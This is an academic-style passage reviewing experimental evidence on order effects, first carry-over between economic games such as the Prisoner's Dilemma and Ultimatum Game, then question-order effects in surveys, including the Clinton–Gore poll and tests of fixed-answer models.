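The PD-PD and filler arms are needed because people often change their answers after a trivial interruption. Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017), in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games*, describe an experiment in which dictators divided money twice and, in between, learned only another participant's birthday. On average they were more selfish the second time. In another experiment, Ultimatum Game responders who could reconsider after filling in a questionnaire rejected fewer offers than responders who had no second chance. If either group had played a different game during the interruption, researchers could easily have mistakenly attributed the change to that game.

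Brosig-Koch and colleagues' own experiment closely resembles the PD-UG-PD arm, with dictator games in place of the Ultimatum Game. Students attended two sessions in one week, then returned for the same two sessions four weeks later and again four weeks after that. Each session consisted of two dictator games, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two more dictator games. The students moved second in the dilemma and stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. They had new partners every time and received no feedback on anyone's choices.

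The researchers analysed the 35 students who attended every session. Between 20% and 29% of them cooperated in the first wave and defected in the last, depending on the version of the dilemma and the first player's move. Only 3% to 9% switched from defecting to cooperating, and at most 9% cooperated in all three waves. The students also became less generous in the dictator games. In the games where they could take money from the other player, they took an average of 302 out of a possible 500 in the first wave, 425 in the second and 496 in the third.

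So some cooperators become defectors after playing other games, even without seeing any results. But the dictator games may not have caused the change, because everyone played the games in the same order and nobody repeated the dilemma immediately or after a filler task. Brosig-Koch and colleagues suggest that students may have cooperated at first because they thought the experimenter expected it, and stopped when they saw that nobody reacted. Alternatively, students may have felt that their earlier generosity entitled them to be selfish. The first explanation seems more likely, since behaviour moved in the same direction in every game where it could. If so, the students learned about the experiment, but what they valued didn't change.

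The one-sided movement is also a problem for the simplest version of the type-indeterminacy model, in which defectors are as likely to switch as cooperators. Most of these students started as defectors, so the model predicts that more people would move towards cooperation than away from it. Its defenders could fairly reply that the model describes choices made minutes apart, and that other influences could have changed the students' choices over eight weeks.

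An experiment at the Kellogg School of Management in 2016 had a similar gap. Its 168 participants played a dictator game, then 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, then another dictator game with a different person. Average giving fell from about 25 units out of 100 to about 19. Some of this fall might have occurred without the Prisoner's Dilemma rounds. Brosig-Koch and colleagues also cite a review of 129 papers which found that dictators give less when they play repeatedly.

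### When players see the results

The largest reported carry-over is in Knez and Camerer's *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (2000). Participants first played a *weak-link game*, in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest number picked. Everyone does best if all players pick 7, but a player who doubts that the others will do so is safer picking a low number. Groups that had coordinated well then played a Prisoner's Dilemma that also had seven options. Cooperation was 71%, compared with 15% to 30% without such a precedent.

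The effect largely disappeared when Knez and Camerer numbered the options differently in the two games. Players seem to have cooperated because they had seen a number work and expected the others to pick it again. If the weak-link game had instead given them a stronger taste for cooperation, they should have cooperated however the options were numbered. Myung (2009), in *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition*, also found more cooperation in a dilemma among groups that had coordinated better beforehand, and likewise argued that the earlier success gave players something to converge on.

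The players had a good reason to change their expectations, and that is enough to explain the result. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues, who cited this experiment as a case for their model, may still be right that nothing justified a new preference. Expectations also explain why changing the numbers in the dilemma matters. A supporter of indeterminate types could say that the renumbered dilemma is a different question, at a different angle to the weak-link game, but the model doesn't explain why changing the numbers should change the angle.

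Strategies can also spread between games that people play at the same time. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010) had each participant play two different games with two different opponents. To predict which game would influence the other, they measured each game's *entropy*, which is zero if every pair reaches the same outcome and rises as the outcomes become more varied. Low-entropy games influenced play in high-entropy games more than the reverse. In one pairing, people cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they were also playing Hawk–Dove, a game in which each side tries to make the other back down.

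A plausible reading is that people who have found a clear way to play one game reuse it in another where they are less sure what to do, because this saves effort. Such a habit needn't involve any change in how much they care about the other player. The experiment can't show whether an earlier game affects a later one, because the two games ran side by side.

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, more plausibly changed what people wanted. They varied how long pairs of players could expect to keep playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players earn more by cooperating in long matches, because a partner can retaliate later, but not in very short ones. Participants then played a dictator game, and those who had been in long matches gave more. The recipient in a dictator game can't do anything, so the givers were not hoping for a return. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that people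 who live under rules that reward cooperation get into the habit of cooperating, and keep doing it for a while where it isn't rewarded.

A habit of this kind may not be a new preference. The players had also spent many rounds watching other people cooperate, so they may have concluded that people in this experiment were supposed to be generous. They had probably also earned more.

At Kellogg, where everyone played both long and short matches, the order made no difference to final giving (19.6 units with the long matches first, 19.0 with the short matches first). Cooperation in the long matches was only about 55%, against roughly 90% in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment, so players may never have formed a habit of cooperating. Most players also adapted quickly to new rules. When the matches changed from short to long, cooperation rose from 18% in the last round under the old rules to 55%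 in the first round under the new ones. When they changed from long to short, it fell from 48% to 40% and then kept falling. The rise was too quick to be a change of taste and is better explained by the new incentives, but the slower decline suggests a little inertia.

### When nobody sees the results

Carry-over between games counts as an order effect in the strict sense only if it occurs without feedback. Maggioni and Rossignoli (2022), in *Being in Someone Else's Shoes*, included two Ultimatum Games in an online survey of 1,008 Italian adults. Half were proposers in the first game and responders in the second, and the other half did the reverse. Responders stated the lowest offer they would accept. Participants had a different partner in each game, did not know in advance that there would be a second game, and learned no results until the end.

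Proposers who had already been responders offered 0.17 points more out of ten, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Responders who had already been proposers demanded 0.32 points less, which was significant at the 1% level. The share of bargains that failed fell from 47% in the first game to 41% in the second, but this drop was not significant at the usual 5% level.

Maggioni and Rossignoli think that playing one role makes people more aware of what the person in the other role wants. Their averages also allow a more ordinary explanation. Across both orders, people offered 4.4 points on average but demanded 4.8. Someone who has just demanded 4.8 may assume that others will demand as much, and raise her offer. That would be a change in her belief about responders. Someone who has just offered 4.4 may feel awkward about insisting on 4.8, and lower her demand so that her two answers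 match. That is closer to a change of preference, because a responder with a fixed minimum doesn't need to guess what the proposer will do.

The same people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, and 89% of them cooperated, with no difference between the two groups. Maggioni and Rossignoli treat this result as one check that the groups were alike, so it can't also test whether playing one kind of game changes play in another.

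Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, studied carry-over between different games. Some participants played a dictator game and then a Prisoner's Dilemma, and others played them in the opposite order. Before the first game, some received a "moral nudge", which drew their attention to what is morally right. Among the 537 people who played the second game, those who had received the nudge were more generous, although the second game had no nudge. The most likely explanation is that they still had right and wrong in mind a few minutes later. The researchers pooled the two orders for this comparison, so it tests whether the nudge carried over, not whether playing a dictator game without a nudge changes play in a later Prisoner's Dilemma.

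Kopsacheilis and Goerg (2023), in *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences*, found that describing themselves is enough to change people's later choices, even without a moral prompt. In three preregistered online studies with 1,000 participants each, people rated their own altruism, patience and willingness to take risks, and made choices about money that measure the same traits. For altruism, they chose how much of a sum to give to charity. A random half rated themselves before each task and the other half afterwards. The money was imaginary in Study 1, while some of the choices in Study 2 were for real money.

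| | Self-rating first | Task first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of imaginary money given to charity | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| Gift to charity out of a real £10 | £3.93 | £3.18 |
| Patience in the task, imaginary money (0 to 1) | 0.478 | 0.416 |
| Patience in the task, real money (0 to 1) | 0.440 | 0.418 |
| Self-rated altruism, Study 1 (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Self-rated altruism, Study 2 (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.5 |

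People who had just called themselves generous gave more, and people who had just given little called themselves less generous. Risk-taking in the tasks didn't depend on the order in any of the studies.

The data are too weak to support Kopsacheilis and Goerg's conclusion that real payment protects choices about patience from order effects. They base it on the difference in the fourth row, which is not statistically significant. The effect of order was 0.062 with imaginary money and 0.022 with real money, and with about 500 people per group, a gap that size between the two studies could easily be chance. The real payments also put little money at stake. Only one participant in twenty had a choice carried out, and only one choice from all the tasks, so pledging an extra 75p cost less than 4p on average. A donor might pay that much to protect her self-image but not the full 75p.

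Beliefs about other players can't explain the larger gifts, because a charity makes no move in response. Feedback can't explain them either, because no one learned a result. Either the self-rating briefly made people care more about giving, or it made them more reluctant to be stingy, since a small gift would contradict what they had just written. The second explanation requires only a stable wish to think well of oneself.

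The same studies also found an order effect that came from how people interpreted a question, not from changed preferences. In Study 1, self-rated patience correlated with patience in the task at 0.49 when the task came first, but only at 0.27 when the rating came first. The rating question asked about giving up "something" today for a future benefit, which could mean dieting or revising for an exam, but people who had just chosen between sums of money knew to think about patience with money. When Kopsacheilis and Goerg reworded the question in Study 3 to be explicitly about money, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.38 respectively.

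### Asking about beliefs first

Asking players what they expect others to do can change how they play. In *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, Croson (2000) asked some participants to guess what the others would do before making their own choice. They cooperated less than participants who simply chose, both in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in a *public goods game*, where members of a group decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The participants who guessed may have learned about the game without any feedback. To make a guess, players have to study the payoffs from the other player's side, and some may notice only then that defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Cooperation could therefore fall without any change in their preferences or even in their estimate of other people.

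Gächter and Renner (2010) found the opposite effect in a study of belief elicitation in public goods experiments. Participants paid for accurate guesses tended to contribute more than those who made unpaid guesses or none. The game ran for several rounds, so players could respond to each other, which makes it hard to say whether the guessing changed beliefs, preferences or neither. An experimenter can safely conclude from the two studies only that the belief question should come after the last choice or go to only some participants.

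Influence also runs from choices to beliefs. Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann (2014) had people play both roles in a dilemma where one player moves first. Those who cooperated as second movers expected more of the other second movers to cooperate, and most people then chose a first move that fit their expectations. When the researchers told players how many second movers had cooperated, players' own second moves still helped predict their first moves. So beliefs explained part of the link between the two choices, and preferences seem to have explained some of the rest.

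One game can affect another even if nobody reports a result, because a player can treat her own behaviour as evidence of how others will behave. A proposer who surprises herself by making a stingy offer may expect less of strangers in the next dilemma. Denolf and colleagues explain how choices and beliefs influence each other by treating them as questions that don't commute. But a player with fixed preferences could show some of the same influence if she thinks she is fairly typical.

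### Evidence that people stay the same

Several experiments looked for such changes and found little. In *Hot vs. Cold* (Brandts and Charness, 1998), students in Barcelona played a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma twice, once in each role, with a new partner the second time and without learning the result of the first game. Among students who moved second in the first game, 13 of 30 responded to cooperation with cooperation, compared with 13 of 31 among those who moved second in the second game, after a turn as first mover. Individuals were also consistent across roles. Of the 13 students who had repaid cooperation in the first game, 8 cooperated as first movers in the second, compared with 2 of the 17 who had exploited it.

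These are signs of stability, but with about 30 people in each group, Brandts and Charness could reliably detect only differences of at least around 35 percentage points. They could easily have missed an effect half the size of Knez and Camerer's.

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same people play several games, including an Ultimatum Game and a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. They found little sign that the order of the games mattered. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky's example uses the same two games, so this result counts against a large effect of order on group averages. It is weaker evidence about individual players, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

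In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bland, Roiser and colleagues (2017) had 200 people play both games against computer opponents, in random order. Those who defected more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma tended to make lower offers in the Ultimatum Game, with a correlation of −0.48. Bland and colleagues don't report a comparison between the two orders, although their design would allow one. It would be an imperfect test of whether one game changes play in the next, because participants saw the results of each round and knew they were playing against a machine.

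Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, also found that people who cooperate in the dilemma tend to give more in the dictator game. Almost everyone who gave money as a dictator had cooperated in the dilemma, but many cooperators gave nothing. Capraro and colleagues took this as support for a "cooperative phenotype", a general tendency to cooperate that differs from person to person. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had proposed the idea after finding that people's choices were correlated across several games and that the differences between people lasted.

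Correlations between games played back to back are weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because carry-over can produce them. If people like their second choice to match their first, the two choices will correlate even if nobody has a settled tendency to cooperate. Capraro, Jordan and Rand report "contagion effects" between the dilemma and the dictator game, and warn that these make it hard to get a clean measure of either. Correlations between games played months apart are stronger evidence, since few people would still be trying to match their earlier choice.

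Lasting differences between people are also compatible with carry-over. If playing an Ultimatum Game made everyone ten percentage points less likely to cooperate, the most cooperative people would still be the most cooperative afterwards. Average behavior can be stable too, at least in some games. Brosig-Koch and colleagues found that their own participants became much more selfish over repeated sessions, but they note that another team used the same design with a public goods game and found that average cooperation hardly changed.

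If playing games permanently changed people's preferences, regular participants in experiments should behave differently from newcomers. *Does Experience Affect Fairness, Reciprocity and Cooperation in Lab Experiments?* (Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani, 2016) compared 67 people who had taken part in at least 15 experiments with 67 who had taken part in one to five. Everyone played a dictator game, an Ultimatum Game, a *trust game* (in which one player sends money, which is increased before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return) and a Prisoner's Dilemma, in that order and without feedback. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 57% of the experienced group and 63% of the less experienced group defected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also behaved similarly in the other games.

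A study with groups of this size could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 24 points. People who keep coming back to a laboratory may also have been unusual from the start. Medda and colleagues cite other studies with different results. In some, experienced participants were less generous or contributed less to a public good. In an experiment in India, they cooperated more than novices, but only under time pressure.

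Medda and colleagues' experiment also contains a rough version of the PD-UG-PD arm. After the first round of four games, everyone played all four again twice, knowing whether their partner was a veteran or a novice. Each person therefore played a Prisoner's Dilemma, then an Ultimatum Game and two other games, and then the dilemma again. The researchers report that novices did not change their behaviour, but they infer this from the constant in a regression that controls for age and other traits. The constant applies to a hypothetical person with a value of zero for every trait, including age. For defection, its margin of error is nearly 40 percentage points either way when partners had the same level of experience, and more than 45 when they had different levels. A count of how many of the 54 or so original cooperators later defected would be more informative, although the new information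 about partners could have caused some of the switches.

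## How question order changes answers in surveys

Researchers can test for order effects more easily in surveys than in games. In a *split-ballot experiment*, they randomly divide a sample in two and ask both halves the same questions in different orders. Respondents have no partner, so lower expectations of another player can't explain a difference in their answers. National polls also reach far more people than most laboratories do. But each respondent normally answers each question only once, so a split ballot can't show individuals changing their answers.

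An earlier question can shift a later answer towards whatever it brought to mind (*assimilation*) or away from it (*contrast*). A woman who has just described a generous friend might rate her neighbours as kinder than she otherwise would, which is assimilation, or find them rather mean by comparison, which is contrast. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which differ in the direction they predict.

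### Being fair to both sides

In the most famous experiment, from 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked about 1,200 Americans whether Communist reporters should be allowed into the United States to send news home. When this question came first, 37% said yes, but 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

Schuman and Ludwig (1983) explained such results by a *norm of even-handedness*. Someone who has just said that Russia should let American reporters in will find it awkward to say that America should keep Russian reporters out. Under this norm, the second answer should move towards the first. The side people like less should gain support when it is asked about second, and the side they like more should lose support. If people like both sides equally, order should make no difference.

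The reporters experiment can't test that last prediction, because most Americans in 1948 strongly favoured one side. A 1947 Gallup poll is more useful. It asked 2,634 Americans whether businesses should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates, and whether labour unions should. Stark, Silber and colleagues put the same questions to 11 samples in ten countries between 2013 and 2015, in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (2018). The table gives the percentage who said yes in the original poll and in eight of the new samples.

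| | Businesses, asked first | Businesses, asked second | Unions, asked first | Unions, asked second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947 | 13 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| United States, 2014 | 37 | 43 | 43 | 38 |
| Canada | 18 | 23 | 24 | 19 |
| Netherlands | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Denmark | 46 | 48 | 33 | 38 |
| Taiwan | 21 | 19 | 10 | 15 |
| Iceland | 9 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
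| Germany (larger sample) | 12 | 11 | 11 | 13 |

In the four countries that preferred unions, businesses gained four to six points when the question about them came second. In Denmark and Taiwan, which preferred businesses, unions gained about five points when they came second. In the two German samples, and in Norway and Sweden, people favoured neither side and order made no significant difference. This pattern is good evidence for the norm, because if people had simply become more permissive as the interview went on, both sides should have gained everywhere.

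Some results fit the even-handedness explanation less well. Icelanders preferred businesses, yet businesses gained support when asked about second. An even-handed person who has just refused businesses should also refuse unions, but the side people liked more lost significant support only in the United States and Canada. Perhaps people find it easier to extend a right to a group they dislike than to withhold one from a group they like.

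The method is also slightly biased towards the theory. Stark and colleagues used answers to whichever question came first both to decide which side each country preferred and to calculate the order effect. If the Dutch respondents who heard the business question first happened to be unusually hostile to business, the Netherlands would look more pro-union than it is, and support for business would seem to rise when that question came second. Most samples had over a thousand people, so chance differences like this can't explain the whole pattern, but they could exaggerate it.

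When Schuman and Presser repeated the reporters experiment in 1980, the gap was considerably narrower than in 1948. One possible reason is that Americans had become better educated, and more of them thought of the other side without prompting. Another is that they had become less hostile to Communist countries, in which case the norm would have changed fewer answers.

Many Labs 1, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, used 36 samples and replaced the Communist countries with North Korea or another country chosen by the local team. Stark and colleagues report that the effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in only 36% of the samples, but highly significant when the samples were combined. The individual failures are weak evidence against the effect because 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people. An experimenter needs about 95 people per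 order, or 190 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a 20-point gap between 40% and 60%.

### Two questions about abortion

Even-handedness makes the second answer resemble the first, but in another classic experiment the second answer moved away from the first. In 1979, Schuman and Presser asked roughly 300 Americans whether the law should allow an abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, and whether it should allow one when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Support for allowing it when the woman wants no more children was 61% when that question came first and 48% when it followed the question about a defect. Support in the case of a defect was 84% in one order and 83% in the other.

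Researchers have mainly considered two explanations. The first is *comparison with a standard*. A medium weight feels light to someone who has just put down a heavy one. In the same way, not wanting more children may seem a weak reason for an abortion to someone who has just considered a serious defect. This mechanism predicts contrast, with the weaker reason losing support when it follows the stronger one. It also predicts that the stronger reason will gain support when it follows the weaker one. That didn't happen, but support for the stronger reason was already so high that it had little room to rise.

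The second explanation is a rule of conversation, usually credited to the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers don't ask for information they have just received. If a waiter asks whether you liked the fish and then whether you liked the meal, you will probably take the second question to mean the rest of the meal. A respondent who has just answered the question about a defect may likewise assume that the married woman's baby is healthy. That assumption rules out one good reason for an abortion, so the respondent becomes less likely to say yes. Researchers call this *subtraction*. It also predicts contrast, but the contrast arises because people reinterpret the question, not because a reason looks weaker by comparison.

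The evidence for subtraction is weak. When Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber (1985) asked people why they would or would not allow an abortion for the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects, and people can hardly subtract a reason they aren't considering. Subtraction also takes some mental effort, so it should be more common among well-educated people, but neither Schuman's team nor Stark and colleagues found this.

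The comparison explanation also has problems. It requires people to think a likely defect is the better reason for an abortion. They did in 11 of Stark and colleagues' 14 samples, and the effect appeared in all of those except Japan, though in one of the two American samples it fell just short of significance. But it also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people accepted the two reasons about equally. In Norway, support for the married woman's abortion fell from 86% to 75%. Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question may be too crude to detect a preference between two reasons that most people accept, since people can prefer one and still say yes to both. That could explain the Scandinavian results, but it is harder to explain why, across all the samples, the size of the effect had almost no relation to how much better people thought the defect reason was.

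A third possibility is that people use their answers to signal a general position. Someone who supports abortion only in hard cases may say yes to the first abortion question, whichever it is, to avoid sounding like an opponent. If she has already said yes to the question about a defect, she can say no to the other one. These experiments don't test this idea.

The effect is very robust, although nobody knows what causes it. It was about 10 points in one American sample and 5.5 in the other, and elsewhere it ranged from 3 points in Sweden to 21 in both German samples. Japan may have been an exception because the translators changed the question from whether an abortion should be legal to whether it would be "OK". Japan was also the only country where every interview took place face to face.

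### Life satisfaction

An earlier question can also make some information *accessible*, or easy to bring to mind, when the next question arrives. Suppose an interviewer asks a man about his marriage and then about his life as a whole. He can't review his whole life in a few seconds, so he relies on what he has just been thinking about. This mechanism predicts assimilation, meaning that happily married people should rate their lives higher than they otherwise would, and unhappily married people lower. These shifts could cancel out and leave the average unchanged, so researchers look for a stronger correlation between the two answers.

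Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. When the life question came first, the correlation between the two answers was −.12, indistinguishable from zero. When the dating question came first, the correlation was .66.

Accessibility and the conversational rule lead to opposite predictions. The marriage should weigh more heavily in the man's answer about his life if it is still on his mind, but less heavily if he assumes that the interviewer doesn't want to hear about it again. To separate the two effects, Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, asked German adults how satisfied they were with their relationship and with life, and varied how they introduced the questions.

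| Order and introduction | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Life first | .32 |
| Relationship first | .67 |
| Relationship first, after an introduction announcing both questions | .18 |
| Relationship first, then life "aside from" the relationship | .20 |
| Relationship first, then life "including" the relationship | .61 |

In the bottom four rows, the relationship was equally fresh in people's minds, but the rows differed in whether the questions seemed to belong together. When the interviewer announced the questions as a pair, people apparently treated them as parts of one conversation and left the relationship out of the second answer. The correlation was almost the same as when the interviewer told them to leave it out. Without the announcement, it was close to the correlation for people told to include it. When people answered questions about work, leisure and their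 relationship before the one about life, the correlation was .46, as one would expect if the relationship had to compete with other things on their minds.

The design is clever, but the groups were small, and the main result has not held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) compared the two basic orders with thousands of participants. The correlation was, if anything, slightly weaker when the relationship question came first. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) had already done a meta-analysis of the earlier studies and found that order usually made little difference. They argued that people judge their lives mainly by things that are nearly always on their minds, such as a miserable marriage, which they would consider even without an earlier question to remind them.

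*Many Labs 2* did not test whether people subtract when an interviewer introduces two questions as a pair. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* reports a related effect on another topic. Interviewers telephoned 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho, and people's answers about their state's economy changed when a similar question about their local economy came first.

### Moore's four patterns

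In *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* (2002), Moore classified order effects by how the totals for two questions change, whatever the cause. He compared the total for each person or group when respondents were asked about it first, with nothing to compare it to, and when they were asked about it second. If both totals change, there are four possible effects. A *consistency* effect narrows the gap between the totals, and a *contrast* effect widens it. In an *additive* effect, each total is higher when its question comes second, and in a *subtractive* effect, each is lower.

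Moore illustrated each pattern with a Gallup poll. The percentages below come from the joint answers published in Wang and Busemeyer's *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (2013), and exclude anyone who didn't answer yes or no to both questions.

| Pattern | Question | Yes, asked first (%) | Yes, asked second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy? | 53 | 59 |
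| | Is Al Gore? | 76 | 67 |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest and trustworthy? | 48 | 41 |
| | Is Bob Dole? | 69 | 71 |
| Additive | Do many or almost all white people dislike black people? | 42 | 54 |
| | Do many or almost all black people dislike white people? | 46 | 56 |
| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 66 | 54 |
| | Should Shoeless Joe Jackson? | 48 | 36 |

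Gallup asked 1,002 people the Clinton and Gore questions on 6 and 7 September 1997, when the two men were president and vice-president. Counting respondents who gave no clear answer, 50% called Clinton honest when his name came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figure fell from 68% when his name came first to 60% when it came second. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question, but by three points in answers to the second.

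The joint answers show how this happened.

| | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton is | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Only Gore is | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither is | 28.9% | 21.3% |

Question order barely changed the share of people who gave the two men different answers, which was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. The word "consistency" therefore doesn't mean that people in one order were more careful to give both men the same answer. Instead, the order changed how many people approved of both men and how many approved of neither. When the more trusted man came first, about seven in a hundred people moved from "neither" to "both". The first name seems to have influenced how people judged the second, as one would expect if they think of a president and his vice-president as much alike.

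We can't tell from the table how often people would give matching answers if neither question influenced the other, because everyone heard both. But those two shares are nearly equal, as Wang and Busemeyer had predicted from a model like the one with arrows and axes. Wang, Solloway and colleagues report in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* that this "QQ equality" held up strongly in 70 national surveys.

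The March 1995 poll is weak evidence for a contrast effect. Gingrich's seven-point fall just misses significance at the 5% level in these figures, and Dole's rise of less than three points could easily be chance. A contrast effect is still plausible, since Gingrich was the more divisive of the two Republican leaders and would suffer from a comparison with Dole.

The evidence for the additive example is stronger. Wang and Busemeyer repeated the questions about racial hostility in a laboratory with 224 participants, and each total again rose when its question came second, from 31% to 54% for white hostility and from 39% to 54% for black hostility. The norm of even-handedness doesn't obviously explain this. People judged the two groups about equally hostile when each question came first, and in that case the norm predicts no change. Accessibility explains the rise better, because someone who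 has just thought about racial hostility may find it easier to imagine more of it.

The baseball example may not be an order effect in the strict sense. Before each question, Gallup told people why the player was banned: Rose for betting on baseball, Jackson for taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. People had heard about both scandals by the time they answered the second question, while those who got that question first had heard about only one. The extra information could have changed their answers even if they had never answered the first question. Wang and Busemeyer point out that their model assumes only the first answer affects the second, and this was the only one of the four polls that violated the QQ equality.

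### A national statistic distorted by politics

Order effects matter most to people who track an opinion over time, because a change in the questionnaire can look like a change in public opinion. In 2008, Gallup began interviewing about a thousand Americans a day and asked them, among other things, to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). The economist Angus Deaton used the results in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012) to measure how much the crisis had hurt people.

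Deaton found that the average ladder score shifted sharply when Gallup changed what it asked just before the ladder question. For a time, Gallup asked a random half of respondents about politics first, and they placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than the other half, a larger effect than that of the financial crisis at its worst. An analyst who didn't know when Gallup had added and removed the political questions could easily have reported a collapse or recovery in Americans' well-being that never happened.

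Gallup later inserted a question about people's personal lives between the political questions and the ladder, and most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that accessibility was responsible. People had rated their lives lower because the state of the country was still on their minds, and the added question turned their attention to their own lives. Their lives, and what they wanted from them, are unlikely to have changed between the questions.

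Deaton's result is compatible with Schimmack and Oishi's finding that order has little effect on life satisfaction. Most people already have their marriages and jobs in mind when they judge their lives, so asking about either first does little to change their answers, but few would think of Congress unless asked about it.

### How common and how large

Researchers choose famous examples because the effects are large. Finding out how often order matters in an ordinary questionnaire requires looking at questions that nobody expected to be affected. *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (Smith, 1988) did this with a long-running survey of Americans. In 1988 and 1989, the survey used three random versions of its questionnaire. Each left out some questions, so many of the rest followed different topics in different versions.

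Smith compared the answers to 502 items in the first year and 442 in the second. After he adjusted for the survey's sampling method, about 3% of the comparisons were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. He therefore checked each suspicious item against the other year and against surveys from 1982 to 1987, and asked whether the preceding questions could plausibly explain the difference. Eleven or twelve items passed these checks. Their average effect was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, 11 points, was on whether most people can be trusted. In 1988, 35% said yes after questions about crime control and 43% after questions about other things, such as jobs and how exciting life is.

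Schuman and Presser had similarly searched 113 items in a 1971 survey of Detroit and judged that about three showed real effects. From both searches, Smith estimated that unplanned order effects occur once in every 40 to 60 questions. This is probably too low, because surveys keep questions on one topic together in a fixed order. The General Social Survey, for example, always asked its seven abortion questions in the same order. Effects are most likely between closely related questions, whose order Smith could not vary, so his estimate is of little use for pairs like Clinton and Gore.

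People with strong or well-informed opinions may be less prone to order effects. Smith argues that someone who has already decided on a favourite food can simply report it, while someone who has never thought about it must search her memory and will be swayed by whatever comes up first. His survey fits this idea fairly well, since several of the affected questions were extremely broad, such as whether people are generally helpful, and no basic demographic question was affected. But two of the twelve affected questions asked for factual reports about church. In one of these, "church" could mean a local congregation or a whole denomination, and Smith suspects that earlier questions influenced how people understood the word, which could change the answer of even a respondent who was sure of the facts.

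Education does little to protect people from order effects. Narayan and Krosnick (1996) combined four experiments on even-handedness and found larger effects among less educated people, but Stark and colleagues tested this 44 times with the questions about businesses and unions and found only two significant differences, about what chance would produce. However, education is a crude measure of how much someone knows or cares about a particular issue. Few issues arouse stronger feelings in the United States than abortion, but one earlier question moved the total by ten points in one of the two recent American samples. That shift may have come entirely from people with weak or mixed feelings. Researchers would have to measure how strongly each person feels, as well as their answer, to find out.

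Age may matter more. Researchers have found a larger effect of order on the abortion question among younger people, possibly because they remember the previous question better. Knäuper (2007) warns that because working memory declines with age, older and younger people could respond differently to the same questionnaire. If only younger people shift their answers, a survey could find a generation gap with one question order and none with the other. Schaeffer and Presser (2003) note in *The Science of Asking Questions* that order may have less effect when people read the questions themselves than when an interviewer reads them out.

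Comparisons between large groups can still be very stable. Stark and colleagues compared each country's support for a proposal when the question came first with its support when the question came second. Across countries, the correlations were .97 for business contributions, .95 for union contributions, .91 for abortion when a married woman wants no more children, and .99 for abortion for a defect. Reversing the order would have changed the percentages in many countries, but the countries most in favour of each proposal would have been nearly the same.

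## Can fixed answers explain order effects?

In the simplest account of a survey, everyone already has an answer to every question, and asking one question doesn't change the answers to the others. Together, these two assumptions rule out order effects. Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez (2026), in *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments*, call the first *counterfactual definiteness* and the second *non-invasiveness*.

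People in the Clinton-Gore poll could think that both men are honest, that only Clinton is, that only Gore is, or that neither is. If asking changes nothing, someone who trusts only Gore will say no about Clinton and yes about Gore, whichever name comes first. With random assignment, each combination of answers should then be equally common in both orders, apart from chance. But the share of people who called both men honest was about seven percentage points higher when Gore came first, and the share who called neither honest was about seven points lower.

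Fixed answers don't explain order effects even if people sometimes make random mistakes. If Ana's fixed answer is yes but she says no by mistake one time in ten, she does so equally often whether the question comes first or second.

Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez derive a further test for three questions, which works even if each person answers only two of them. If people have fixed answers that the questions don't change, anyone whose answers to questions 1 and 3 differ must also have different answers to 1 and 2, or to 2 and 3. So the share of people who differ on 1 and 3 can't be larger than the other two shares added together. If 10% differ on 1 and 2, 10% differ on 2 and 3, and 40% differ on 1 and 3, then people don't have three fixed answers of this kind.

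### A first answer that changes a second opinion

Someone can still believe that people have a definite opinion about everything if they accept that voicing one opinion can change another.

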